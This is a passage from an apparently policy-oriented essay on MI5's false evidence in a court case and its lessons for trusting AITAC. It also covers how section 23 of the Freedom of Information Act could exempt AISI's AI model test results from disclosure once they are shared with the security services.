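In *Spies and judges*, Green criticises several of the court's reasons. The judges said a fine would take money away from fighting terrorism, but Green notes that courts fine water companies even though the money could have been spent on preventing pollution. The judges also said they were badly placed to test the evidence, but he points out that testing evidence is a large part of a court's work. He agrees with them that a court cannot simply adopt another investigator's disputed findings. He doubts that anyone will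 bring a prosecution, since prosecutors must also consider the public interest. The decision leaves public embarrassment as MI5's main penalty, which a service that does most of its work in secret can usually avoid.

The case bears directly on how far people should trust AITAC, although the false evidence was about a conversation with a journalist and nothing suggests that MI5 has misled anyone about AI. British courts give special respect to the government's assessments of national security, and Carr and colleagues wrote that this is justified only if judges can have complete confidence in how officials prepare them. The advocates, the High Court, the tribunal and IPCO all had the right to ask MI5 what had happened, but they depended on MI5 to answer honestly, and De Simone's recording was the only evidence that MI5 did not control.

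### Freedom of information and AISI

Like De Simone's recording, AISI's test results could provide evidence from outside the secret services, in this case about AI. How much of AISI's evidence outsiders can see depends partly on the Freedom of Information Act 2000.

MI5, MI6 and GCHQ are outside the Freedom of Information Act, so nobody can use it to request papers from them, AITAC or the NCSC. Section 23 also exempts information held by any other public body if one of the services supplied it or if it relates to them. The same rule covers the National Crime Agency. The exemption is absolute, so it applies even to harmless papers, and officials do not have to consider whether publication would serve the public interest.

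AISI is part of a government department, so the Act applies to it. A journalist can ask for the results of a model test that AISI designed and ran by itself. AISI may refuse, for example to protect national security or a company's commercial interests, but it must weigh the public interest before using those exemptions, and the journalist can appeal to the Information Commissioner. If the journalist asks for AITAC's assessment of the same model, AISI can refuse without weighing the public interest. Emails between AISI and the NCSC about the test would often be exempt too, because they relate to GCHQ.

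As AISI works more closely with the services, more of its files are therefore likely to fall under the absolute exemption, even if nobody intends to hide anything. A result does not become exempt just because AISI sends a copy to MI5, but after a long exchange of drafts and comments it may be hard to separate AISI's own findings from the rest. AISI could prevent much of this by writing up each test as a separate document before it sends the results to AITAC, and publishing whatever is safe to release. Outsiders could then check whether AITAC later described the model as more or less dangerous than AISI had found it.
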